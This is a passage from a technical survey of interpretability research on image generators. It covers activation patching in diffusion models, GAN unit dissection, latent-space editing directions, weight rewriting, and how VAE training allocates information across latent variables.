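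A VAE, or a GAN without prompts, has no input words to swap, so the researcher must first find out what a direction in the latent code does, or intervene on the internal units directly. Image classifiers share part of this difficulty, since a pixel is no easier to name than a number in the noise. Nameable inputs are therefore an advantage of language models over image models generally, though text-to-image systems partly recover it through their prompts.

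### One pass or many

A researcher can locate an activation in GPT-2's single forward pass by its layer and position. A diffusion model runs over many denoising steps, so the researcher must also choose whether to patch an activation at one step or at all of them. A change at an early step alters the input to every later step.

Language models have the same complication when they write more than one token. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) patches an activation at a chosen layer and token step, then lets the model continue writing. Researchers mostly avoid the problem by studying behaviour that shows up in a single next token. They could similarly study one denoising step, but its output is an estimate of the noise, which is harder to relate to questions about the finished picture.

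Iteration also multiplies the cost. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out in a study of robot-control models, every patching measurement needs another full forward pass. Testing each of GPT-2's 144 heads takes 144 passes per prompt pair. Imagine a denoiser with 144 components and T steps. If the researcher patches each component at each step separately and reuses the stored steps before the patch, the number of passes is

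144 × T(T + 1)/2.

This comes to 183,600 passes per pair for 50 steps and 1,440 for four. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) gives 50 as a typical number of steps for early Stable Diffusion models and one to four for SDXL Turbo, so switching models can reduce the number of passes by more than 99 per cent.

Four steps and 144 components produce 576 images per prompt pair, and each image then needs a score. At the 0.78 seconds per image that NegT2IBench reports for its detector, scoring them takes about seven and a half minutes. GPT-2 needs no such extra step because each pass already produces the logits. Gradient-based methods need fewer runs but are not always fast. One of Mazur and colleagues' attribution graphs takes about 40 minutes on a high-end processor.

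There is some evidence that features found in few-step models carry over to slower ones. Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo generating images in one step. The same autoencoders still reconstructed activations well when the model used four steps, and even in the original SDXL, a different model, over 20 steps. This does not show whether the circuits connecting those features also carry over.

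### Reading the middle layers

GPT-2's intermediate layers are unusually easy to read. Each attention head adds a vector h to a running total, and a final matrix turns that total into logits. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

h · (u_Mary − u_John),

where u_Mary and u_John are the matrix's vectors for the two names. Wang and colleagues used the same matrix to check their name-copying heads. They simulated a head attending to a name and translated its output into tokens. The name was among the top five more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Applying the final matrix to the whole running total gives the logit lens, which shows the model's provisional next word at each layer.

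A diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image is a good readout between steps, but there is nothing as convenient within a step. The layers of a U-Net differ in size, so the final layer cannot directly process an earlier layer's output. A diffusion transformer keeps its vectors the same length throughout, so its final layer can do this, but the result is a patch of estimated noise or image instead of a word.

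This difference comes from the outputs themselves, not only from the lack of a suitable tool. Every token in GPT-2's vocabulary has its own direction in the last layer, so the contributions of different heads to a token's logit add up. In a generated image, the redness of a cube depends on which pixels belong to the cube, and those change from picture to picture. Because no fixed direction in the output represents that redness, a simple sum can't show how much each component contributed to it.

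### Principle, cost and habit

The fundamental obstacle is therefore linking a picture to the words people use for it. A classifier or next-token predictor gives a score directly, but scoring a picture against a description requires a separate tool, which makes its own errors. Language models face the same obstacle when the behaviour being studied spans more than one token. For example, no logit measures whether an essay is misleading.

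Barez and colleagues, discussing whether current tools transfer beyond transformers, note that many studies treat the predicted next token as the sign of a behaviour, such as "yes" or "no" in reply to a malicious request. They contrast this with text diffusion models, which fill in several positions at a time over repeated passes. Many existing techniques do not apply directly to these models, even though they have an ordinary vocabulary and their output is easy to name. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from how diffusion models generate rather than from the fact that many of them produce images.

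The survey also notes that researchers built many of the field's tools for the attention layers, feed-forward layers and running totals of transformers. This is less of an obstacle to studying image generators than it used to be, because diffusion transformers have all three. It is a bigger obstacle for U-Nets and for convolutional GANs and VAEs, although circuit analysis began with a convolutional network. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have adapted several techniques, with varying success, to Mamba and RWKV, two language models that replace standard attention with a memory updated at each token.

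Most of the remaining obstacles come from the compute required, but few-step generators have already removed much of that, and fixing a seed adds none. Habit must also explain part of the neglect, since Bau and colleagues were measuring causal effects in GANs with a segmentation model in 2018, four years before the indirect-object paper.

Researchers on language models also made their work easier by studying a sentence with one right answer rather than a whole essay. Generators can be studied on such tasks too. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a diffusion model on sums that wrap round like the hours on a clock, where every answer is right or wrong.

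## What do the units inside a GAN do?

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), the study that removed trees from generated scenes, is probably still the most detailed account of a GAN's units. It examined Progressive GANs, an early design for large, realistic images, each trained to generate one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. A unit here is a convolutional channel. It produces a coarse grid of activations laid out like the picture, so it can be active at the lower left and inactive everywhere else.

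A GAN's later layers build the picture entirely from the activations of the layer before them. If a sofa will appear in the picture, those activations must already contain that information, so finding it with a probe would prove very little. Bau and colleagues instead asked whether the layer encodes the sofa in a small group of units or across all of them.

### Matching units to objects

The first half of the method, dissection, looks for units whose activity coincides with an object. The team generated a picture, enlarged one unit's grid to the size of the picture and marked every pixel where the activation exceeded a threshold. A segmentation model separately marked the pixels that belonged to a class such as "sofa". The score for unit u and class c is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks,

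IoU(u, c) = E|(r_u > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(r_u > t) ∨ s_c(x)|,

where r_u is the enlarged grid, t the threshold, s_c(x) the segmentation mask for picture x, and E an average over many random inputs. The team used separate images to choose the threshold that made the unit's mask most informative about the class.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 2,000 pixels on average, sofas cover 1,500, and the two overlap in 1,000. Together they cover 2,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000 / 2,500 = 0.4. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint, and one in a living-room generator scored 0.29 for sofas. But the team counted any score above 0.05 as a match if the masks also agreed on three quarters of all pixels. In the example, an overlap of 167 pixels would be enough.

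Many units can match the same object. In one layer of 512 units, 65 matched sofas. What the units match also depends on the layer. In a living-room generator with 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no unit in the first layer matched an object; the two exceptions tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects or their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in a kitchen generator when they repeated the analysis in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. That generator's fifth layer matched the most concepts, with 19 units for whole objects and 41 for parts. In a classifier, by contrast, object units are most common in the last convolutional layers.

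The segmentation model limits what dissection can find, because a unit can only receive a label from the model's list. To see how much this mattered, the 2018 team asked people to describe what each of 512 units in a living-room generator responded to. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word. Dissection gave a confident label to 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. It gave no confident label to the other 47. One of them responded to the white bars above and below a letterboxed picture, which were not on the segmentation model's list. People did not agree on a description for the remaining 311 units, about 60 per cent of the layer, so dissection leaves most of the layer unexplained.

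### Switching units off and on

A unit can match trees without helping to produce them. The second half of the method therefore intervenes on a set of units U. Ablation sets their activations to zero, which gives a picture x_a. Insertion sets them to the average value they take where the class is present, which gives a picture x_i. The average causal effect of the units on class c is

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)],

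with the average taken over pictures and positions. If trees cover 26 per cent of the pixels with the units forced on and 8 per cent with them forced off, the effect is 0.18. Dividing by the normal share of tree pixels makes rare and common classes comparable. With a normal share of 20 per cent, the result is 0.9.

Objects usually depend on several units, and there are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. To avoid testing every combination, Bau and colleagues gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1 that set how far it was forced on or off. They used gradient descent to adjust all the strengths together to increase the units' causal effect on the object, with a penalty for large strengths, and kept the 20 units with the highest strengths.

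In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 units removed most of the people from the pictures. Ablating other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely vanished. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, where paintings sometimes replaced them. The team suggested that a generator can hardly produce a scene without the objects that define it, such as the chairs in a conference room. But chairs could also depend on many more than 20 units, in which case the remaining units would compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2. Ablating 20 units cannot distinguish between these explanations.

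Some units produced visible flaws. A person could pick out 20 such units in about ten minutes by looking through the pictures that activated each unit most. Ablating these 20 units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. The FID compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike. People preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4 per cent of the time.

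The random control makes this a convincing causal result, but the size of the gain does not apply to the generator's ordinary output, because the team chose the 10,000 test pictures that strongly activated the faulty units. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the same work, reports different figures, a fall from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units. The pattern is the same, so the conclusion holds, but the exact numbers should not be given much weight.

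### Why no door appears in the sky

The most revealing experiment inserted doors into pictures of churches. The team set 20 door units in layer 4 to fixed values at one position, then repeated this with the same values at other positions in the picture. A door often appeared when the position was on a building, and its size, orientation and style suited the wall. This worked particularly well where there was already a window. No door appeared in trees or sky.

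The door units therefore push the later layers towards producing a door, instead of containing a picture of one, and the result depends on the surroundings. The team measured how much the insertion changed each subsequent layer, and found that the change grew until layer 12. The insertion also changed the final feature layer more near buildings than near trees or sky, so the later layers must weaken or cancel an unsuitable door.

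Bau and colleagues listed as open questions how the network cancels the door signal and why a door can't appear in the sky at all. Their experiment narrows the cancellation down to the layers after the fourth, but it doesn't identify the units that respond to sky or the weights through which they act on the door signal. The study therefore established the causal role of several groups of units but did not identify a circuit.

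### Directions in the latent code

Much of the research that followed moved from the units to the generator's input. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, looked for directions in the latent code that change one attribute of a face. They generated 500,000 faces and used a separate classifier to score each for age, smile, gender, eyeglasses and pose. For each attribute they took 10,000 latent codes with the highest scores and 10,000 with the lowest, and fitted a flat boundary between the two groups on most of them. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary, then

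z′ = z + αn

moves a code z across it. A positive α along the age direction makes the face older and a negative one makes it younger.

For Progressive GAN, the boundaries classified over 95 per cent of held-out extreme examples correctly, but the figure for ordinary faces was only guaranteed to exceed 75 per cent. The attributes also interfered with each other. Making a face older could make it more male, much as age and gender went together in the training photographs. To remove the overlap, Shen and colleagues replaced the first direction n₁ with

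n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂,

which is perpendicular to the second direction n₂. With n₁ = (1, 0) and n₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6 and the corrected direction is (0.64, −0.48). Moving along it leaves the second attribute's predicted score unchanged.

In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found directions without a classifier. They worked with StyleGAN, a later design in which a small network first converts the random input z into an intermediate code w, which goes to every layer of the generator. They sampled many values of w and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the samples varied most. A person then moved along each direction and named what changed. In all the models they explored, only about the first 20 components made large changes to layout and viewpoint, while later ones changed appearance and detail.

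As a check, the team held the first eight components fixed for a picture of a cat and randomised the rest. The cat's pose stayed roughly the same while its appearance changed. Eight random directions had no such distinctive role. But many components mixed concepts. Making a car sportier also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog often opened its mouth. A direction for wrinkles had no significant effect on children's faces.

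These edits are causal in a limited sense, since changing a generator's input is expected to change the picture. The more substantive finding is that moving the code in one straight direction often changes a nameable attribute across many pictures. This doesn't show which internal components turn the change in the code into wrinkles, or what stops them from adding wrinkles to a child.

Shen and colleagues also gave the edited code to only some of StyleGAN's 18 layers, which showed which layers affect each attribute. Editing along the pose direction in every layer raised the pose score by 0.51, and doing so in only the first two layers raised it by 0.42. Gender depended mostly on the third and fourth layers, which accounted for 0.44 of a total change of 0.45. Editing the last ten layers barely affected any of the five attributes, presumably because those layers mainly handle skin colour, background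 and other texture.

This agrees with *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (2019), which found that early layers of a scene generator control the layout, middle layers the objects and late layers the final rendering. It also fits the dissection results, since the first layer of a Progressive GAN may have had almost no object units because it controlled the layout, which a search for units that match objects such as sofas would miss. Layer numbers don't correspond exactly between designs, but the order from layout to objects to surface detail appears in all three studies.

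### One channel at a time

Because each number in w affects whole layers, changing one usually alters several things. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, studied the stage after w in StyleGAN2, the next version of the design. Each layer there converts w into a separate number for every channel, called a style parameter, which scales the weights attached to that channel. A generator of 1,024 by 1,024 faces has 6,048 style parameters for its feature maps and another 3,040 for converting those maps to colours. The second group affected only the colour of the image.

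The team scored z, w and the style parameters from 0 to 1 on disentanglement and completeness. Disentanglement is high if each number in the representation captures at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one of those numbers.

| Representation | Disentanglement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random input z | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Intermediate code w | 0.54 | 0.57 |
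| Style parameters | 0.75 | 0.87 |

To find channels with a local effect, Wu and colleagues computed how each part of a picture would respond to a small change in each style parameter, and compared the affected area with a segmentation of the face. Across 1,000 pictures, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels each consistently affected the same region. Most were in the middle layers, where Bau and colleagues had found object units. Four channels for the ear separately controlled its shape, its visibility and the presence of an earring. The proportion of local channels was much lower in other generators, 15.3 per cent for cars and 7.8 per cent for bedrooms, so faces may be unusual in having so many.

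The team also looked for channels that controlled any of 26 named attributes. They found at least one channel for 16 of them, including grey hair, but none for the other ten, such as "young" and "chubby", which involve several changes at once.

This is causal evidence about individual channels, because changing one number while holding the others fixed changes the picture in a specific way. The labels are less certain, because the authors judged by eye whether a change was meaningful. They accepted between four and ten of the ten most localised channels for each region of the face. More recently, *Generative Fields* (2025) also reported that edits to pose and expression in StyleGAN2 depend mainly on a few channels.

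### Rewriting a layer

All these methods change the generator's activations but not its weights. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the weights in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*. They treated one convolutional layer as an associative memory, a matrix W that stores pairs of vectors called keys and values. Multiplying W by a key k retrieves its value, v ≈ Wk. In a generator, the key is the activations at one position, such as where the top of a tower will be, and the value is the small patch of activations that the layer produces there.

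To attach a new value v* to a key k* while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible, the weights should change by

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where C = KKᵀ summarises all the existing keys K, and the vector Λ is whatever makes W₁k* equal v*. Take a memory with two keys, (1, 0) for domes and (0, 1) for windows, and the single-number values 3 and 5. Then W₀ = (3, 5) and C is the identity matrix. To change the dome's value to 7, the formula adds 4 × (1, 0), giving W₁ = (7, 5), and the window's value stays at 5. When keys overlap, C⁻¹ tilts the update away from the other common keys. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the team found Λ by optimisation but kept the direction C⁻¹k*.

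In a GAN that generates images of churches, an edit of this kind turned 92 per cent of dome pixels into spires. Retraining all the weights on the same examples converted only 41 per cent and changed the rest of the picture far more. The edit also turned 49 per cent of dome pixels into trees, compared with 10 per cent for retraining, although probably no training photograph showed a tree in place of a dome.

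The same generator sometimes produced watermarks like those on stock photographs. In 1,000 pictures, the team counted 64 in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Ablating the 30 units most correlated with the text removed all the watermarks in the middle but left six at the bottom. Ablating 60 units left four watermarks and began to distort the church. Changing the weights along a single direction removed every watermark and barely altered the rest of the picture, although this method used a successful ablation result as its target. This suggests that the watermark corresponds better to a direction across many units than to any set of whole units.

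A further experiment examined how a Progressive GAN relates objects to each other. When someone adds a window to the wall of a generated kitchen, the model also adds reflections to the table. Using 15 pairs of pictures, the team found a change in one direction of one layer's weights that reversed this rule, so that adding windows reduced the reflections. This is the closest any of these studies came to intervening on a mechanism. But it doesn't show that the layer stores the rule, because the edit could equally override a computation that takes place elsewhere.

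*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapted the technique to classifiers and used it to make a network treat wooden wheels as ordinary ones. This is a rare case of a method for studying generators being useful for classifiers.

### Newer tools

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a sparse-autoencoder, transcoder or circuit study of a GAN's generator. In 2025, Roy and colleagues still listed GAN Dissection under recent research on generative models. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a survey from the same year, explains how to control a generator with GANSpace, a method from 2020.

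*Disentangling Regional Primitives for Image Generation* (2024) comes closest to the newer methods. It splits the activations of StyleGAN, BigGAN and other generators into sparse components, each involving only a few activations. Replacing StyleGAN's activations with random numbers removed the sparsity, so it reflects something the generator learned and is not just a product of the method. But a list of components doesn't explain how those in one layer produce those in the next.

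Other recent work mainly uses GANs for purposes other than explaining how they work. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds a part to an existing GAN or diffusion model that represents the model's content as concepts people can understand and adjust. This improves control over the output but doesn't explain how the original network worked. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses StyleGAN's latent codes as the input to a classifier, so the GAN is a tool for explaining another network.

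Finding where the generator cancels the door would be a good first problem for circuit methods. An experimenter could turn on the same door units on a wall and in the sky, then patch activations between the two cases layer by layer to find where the signal disappears. Each test would take little compute because a GAN generates a picture in a single pass.

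## How does a VAE divide information among its latent variables?

A VAE's training penalises every latent variable that carries information about the image. The penalty has a simple formula, so researchers can predict some features of the latent code before looking inside the network. A GAN's training does not control how much each number in the latent code matters, so researchers have to search for useful directions afterwards.

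### What one latent variable costs

The decoder of a VAE defines p(x|z), the probability of an image x given a code z, and the codes follow a standard bell curve p(z). The probability of an image is the average of p(x|z) over all possible codes. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network, so VAE training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

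Here q(z|x) is the bell curve that the encoder gives for image x, and E averages over codes drawn from it. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's curve is from the standard one. With squared error and the signs reversed, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² / 2v + β · KL,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, v is the noise variance the decoder assumes for each pixel, and β is a weight. The original VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE, a variant from 2017, usually has a larger value.

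For a single latent variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the KL term is the average of ln q(z) − ln p(z). The first part averages to −½ ln(2πσ²) − ½ and the second to −½ ln(2π) − ½(μ² + σ²), so

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

The encoder adds independent noise to each latent, so the total penalty is the sum of these costs.

Suppose the encoder gives μ = 0 and σ = 1 for one latent, whatever the image. The KL penalty for that latent is ½(0 + 1 − 0 − 1) = 0, but the latent is pure noise, and the decoder works best without using it. If the encoder instead gives μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 for a particular image, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1), or about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits). A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

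Keeping the second latent reduces the loss only if it lowers the reconstruction term by more than 2.3β. If it lowers that term by 5, keeping it reduces the loss by 2.7 when β = 1. When β = 4, the penalty is 9.2, so keeping the latent raises the loss by 4.2.

The encoder can also reduce the KL divergence by making a latent noisier instead of shutting it down. When the encoder and decoder are linear and the data vary along one direction with variance s², minimising the loss gives two cases. If s² is greater than βv, the latent stays active, with σ² = βv/s² and an average KL divergence of ½ ln(s²/βv). Otherwise it shuts down, with μ = 0 and σ = 1.

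If the data has three independent directions with variances 10, 3 and 0.5, and v = 1, then with β = 1 the first two directions each get an active latent and the third gets none. With β = 4, only the first direction still has an active latent, and that latent's noise variance rises from 0.1 to 0.4. With β = 16, no latents are active. Since β and v appear only as a product, values of β from different papers can be compared only if the reconstruction error is on the same scale.

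Deep nonlinear VAEs show much the same division as linear ones. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) distinguished active latents, which have little noise, from passive ones, which are almost all noise and are ignored by the decoder. They calculated a simplified KL term by assuming that every latent is either active or passive. In β-VAEs trained on five datasets, this value stayed within 3 per cent of the actual KL term for at least 90 per cent of training.

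### Why latents line up with separate factors

The penalty explains how many latents stay active, but it is less obvious why one latent should represent the angle of a face and another its brightness, instead of each representing a mixture of the two.

Let a and b be independent, normally distributed numbers for angle and brightness. The mixtures

z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and z₂ = (a − b)/√2

are also independent and normally distributed. A decoder that receives z₁ and z₂ can recover a and b and produce exactly the same images. A training method that has access only to the images therefore can't tell which pair is the "right" one. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this in general. For any set of two or more independent latents, there are infinitely many equivalent sets in which every new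 latent depends on every old one. Disentanglement without labels is therefore impossible unless something about the method and the data happens to favour the right axes.

Rolínek and colleagues found such a bias in the encoder's noise. The encoder gives the noise in each latent its own standard deviation, σ, but keeps the noise uncorrelated between latents. The researchers assume that VAE designers chose uncorrelated noise mainly for convenience, which is why their paper's title includes "by accident".

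Close to any one image, the decoder is roughly linear. Moving latent j slightly changes the image in proportion to a vector cⱼ, so the encoder's noise adds an expected squared error of

σ₁²‖c₁‖² + σ₂²‖c₂‖² + …

The KL term contains −ln σ² for every latent, so fixing the KL term roughly fixes the product of the σ values. In an example from the paper, the decoder's vectors are c₁ = (4, −3, 5) and c₂ = (1, 1, −1), and the error is 50σ₁² + 3σ₂². If σ₁σ₂ must equal 0.01, the smallest error is 2√(50 × 3) × 0.01, or about 0.245. Reaching it requires much less noise on the first latent than on the second. If the encoder rotates the code by 45 degrees and the decoder undoes the rotation, the two coefficients become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to 0.524, more than twice as large.

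The unrotated code does better because one latent affects the image strongly and the other weakly, so most of the noise can go into the weak latent, where it changes the image little. In general, the smallest achievable error grows with the product of the lengths of the c vectors, and the rotation that minimizes this product puts the vectors at right angles. Principal component analysis (PCA) also describes data by perpendicular directions that differ as much as possible in variance, so a VAE does something close to PCA around each image.

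To test this, Rolínek and colleagues built a β-VAE whose encoder could also output correlations between latents, which removes the supposed cause. They compared it with other networks on dSprites, a dataset of white shapes that vary in form, size, rotation and position. Disentanglement scores run from 0 to 1, and a lower distance means the decoder's vectors are closer to being at right angles to each other.

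| Network | Disentanglement | Distance from right angles |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Standard VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of the β-VAE's advantage, even though the KL penalty remained. This is good evidence that the independent noise produces that advantage.

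But principal directions are not always the factors a person would name. If angle and brightness change the image by equal amounts, a VAE can encode mixtures of the two just as well as each one separately. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) made small changes to the images in standard datasets that altered the pattern of variance but kept all the factors intact. The leading VAE methods then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method that was not a VAE did as well as before. The earlier successes therefore depended a good deal on the pattern of variance in the original datasets.

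*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) approaches the same question through rate-distortion theory, which relates the error in a reconstruction to the amount of information available for it. The paper proposes raising the code's capacity gradually during training. The linear case suggests why this could help. As capacity grows, the direction with the largest variance is the first to be worth encoding in a latent, and the others follow one by one.

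Even with a bias in the right direction, the results depend heavily on the random seed. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 seeds on each of seven datasets. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the seed. The team also could not reliably pick out the good models without labels. Settings that scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another dataset only 59.3 per cent of the time.

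This fits what Rolínek and colleagues saw when they retrained the same β-VAE several times. The runs differed in how close the decoder's vectors came to right angles, and those that came closer had higher disentanglement scores. The mechanism does operate, but a single training run may not bring the vectors close enough to right angles to separate the factors.

### Interventions on six kinds of VAE

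A disentanglement score shows how well latents match known factors. It doesn't show how strongly a latent affects the output or which parts of the encoder set its value. In their 2025 paper on VAEs, Roy and colleagues tried to measure both through interventions at four levels:

- **Input:** change one factor, such as the position of a shape, and record which latents respond.
- **Latent code:** set one latent to a range of values from −3 to 3 and decode each result.
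- **Activations:** apply activation patching to single neurons.
- **Mediation:** estimate how much of a factor's effect on the code passes through a given layer or channel.

They summarised the results in three measures. The first, causal effect strength, is the average squared change in the output when latent i takes a new value:

CES(i) = E‖D(z) − D(z̃ᵢ)‖²,

where D is the decoder and z̃ᵢ is the altered code. The second, specificity, is

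S(i) = 1 / (H(pᵢ) + ε),

where pᵢ gives each pixel's share of the total change, H is the entropy of those shares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A latent that alters only a small patch has low entropy and high specificity. The third, modularity, compares K interventions on different factors:

M = 1 − (2 / K(K−1)) Σ |ρ(Δaᵢ, Δaⱼ)|.

The sum runs over all pairs of interventions, Δaᵢ lists how much intervention i changes each neuron in a layer, and ρ is the correlation between two such lists. If three interventions have pairwise correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, modularity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

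Roy and colleagues applied these measures to a standard VAE, a β-VAE with β = 4 and four other variants. FactorVAE and β-TC-VAE penalise statistical dependence between latents, and DIP-VAE-II penalises their covariance. VQ-VAE replaces the continuous code with entries from a fixed codebook of 512 vectors. Each continuous model had ten latents. All six models were trained on five datasets with three seeds, for a total of 90 training runs.

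The main finding is a trade-off between effect strength and disentanglement. The DCI score, used here to measure disentanglement, is high when each latent helps predict only one factor.

| Dataset | Effect strength, standard VAE → β-VAE | Disentanglement, standard VAE → β-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.23 → 5.02 | 0.10 → 0.31 |
| 3DShapes (coloured objects in a room) | 22.85 → 18.84 | 0.67 → 0.81 |
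| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 15.86 → 14.85 | 0.10 → 0.09 |
| SmallNORB (grey objects) | 3.40 → 2.37 | 0.27 → 0.22 |

The objective predicts the fall in effect strength. In the linear example, the squared change in the image per unit of the latent is s² − βv, so for the direction with variance 10 it falls from 9 to 6 when β rises from 1 to 4. The gain in disentanglement is less certain and appeared on only two of these four datasets.

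Across the continuous variants, Roy and colleagues report a correlation between effect strength and disentanglement of −0.95 on dSprites and −0.98 on 3DShapes. The correlation was not significant on CelebA (0.18) or SmallNORB (0.49). CelebA has few independent factors for a disentanglement method to isolate because its attributes depend on one another. For example, most people with beards are men.

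The two strong correlations rest on very few points. The dSprites correlation has five, and it drops to about −0.4 without the β-VAE. The reported 3DShapes correlation matches the published averages only if DIP-VAE-II is left out, which leaves four points; with all five, it is −0.92. The β-TC-VAE point also nearly duplicates the one for the standard VAE. β-TC-VAE splits the KL term into three parts that can be weighted separately, but the team gave all three a weight of 1, which adds up to the ordinary KL term. Its effect strength on dSprites was 8.234, compared with 8.231 for the standard VAE.

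A separate experiment gives better evidence for the trade-off because it changes only β. As β rose from 1 to 16 on dSprites, effect strength fell steadily from 8.1 to 3.1. Disentanglement rose from 0.09 to 0.57 overall, but dipped from 0.47 at β = 4 to 0.38 at β = 8. The dip may be chance, because each setting had only one run and the three runs at β = 4 in the main experiment ranged from 0.16 to 0.47. By contrast, making FactorVAE's penalty eight times stronger changed almost nothing.

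Roy and colleagues attribute the trade-off to latent shutdown. They argue that the β-VAE suppresses some latents and leaves the rest to specialise, which works until there are nearly as many factors as latents. Their results only partly fit this explanation. They counted a latent as active if its effect strength exceeded 1, and all ten of the β-VAE's latents were active on dSprites, where disentanglement improved most. The weakest scored 1.06, so the penalty had certainly weakened it, but the decoder still used it. The β-VAE also did worse than the standard VAE on SmallNORB, even though SmallNORB has five factors, the same number as dSprites.

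The fifth dataset, MPI3D, has seven factors. The DCI score failed on this dataset, so Roy and colleagues used the mutual information gap, which is high when one latent carries much more information about a factor than any other latent does. The β-VAE scored 0.049, compared with 0.085 for the standard VAE, and two of its ten latents were inactive, which fits the explanation. But the team names FactorVAE as the best model for this dataset, with a score of 0.079, while their full results place it fourth, behind DIP-VAE-II (0.105), β-TC-VAE (0.088) and the standard VAE.

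The VQ-VAE reconstructed images well but had an effect strength of only 0.17 on dSprites. The likely reason is that a small change to the code leaves it closest to the same codebook entry, so the decoder receives the same input. Roy and colleagues suggest swapping one entry for another instead. On 3DShapes the VQ-VAE scored 9.4, higher than any network on dSprites, although they describe its scores as near zero on every dataset. Sweeping a discrete code understates its influence, by an amount that evidently varies a lot with the data.

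The measures that come closest to describing a circuit are the least convincing. In the latent layer on dSprites, the β-VAE had the highest disentanglement of the six networks but the lowest modularity, 0.001. For shape, the mediation test on the same network gave 0.139 and 0.120 for the first two convolutional layers but only 0.001 for the third. The researchers conclude that the early layers do most of the processing. But the encoder is a simple chain, so everything the first two layers contribute must pass through the third. The low figure probably reflects how the team applied the test more than where the network processes shape.

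These networks are also tiny. Most have about 500,000 parameters, while the decoder in FLUX.1's autoencoder has about 50 million. Small networks are a sensible place to develop methods. The β experiment gives a clear causal result about individual latents, but it doesn't explain how the layers of the encoder or decoder compute anything.

### Narrow latents and tables of records

In a second paper, from 2026, Roy and colleagues corrected a flaw in their measure of effect strength. They had swept every latent from −3 to 3, which is reasonable for a latent whose values normally cover that range. But if a latent's values stay within a few tenths of zero, the sweep gives the decoder codes it never receives in practice, which exaggerates the latent's influence.

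The corrected measure sweeps each latent over three of its own effective standard deviations on either side of its mean. This effective value, σ_eff, is the larger of two numbers: the spread of the latent's means across the dataset and its typical noise σ for a single image. If the decoder is roughly linear, then

corrected strength / original strength ≈ σ_eff,

so the fixed sweep overstates a latent with σ_eff = 0.1 tenfold.

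The tenfold error occurs only when a latent's σ for each image and the spread of its means across the dataset are both about 0.1. If σ is 0.1 but the means vary by about 1, as they can in an active latent, σ_eff is 1 and the correction changes nothing. Roy and colleagues say latents with both values near 0.1 are common under a strong KL penalty, but the KL formula suggests the opposite. Such a latent has an average KL of about 1.8 nats. If the encoder multiplied its values by seven and the decoder divided them by seven, the images would stay the same and the KL would fall to about 0.35 nats. Training should therefore tend to widen narrow latents. The correction is right in principle, but it may matter less for well-trained VAEs than the tenfold example implies.

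In the second paper, Roy and colleagues also tested whether findings about image VAEs hold for tables of records, such as bank customers or wines. They trained five kinds of VAE on four such tables and on dSprites, in 75 runs. They used fully connected networks and redefined both effect strength and modularity, so their numbers can't be compared with those in the first paper.

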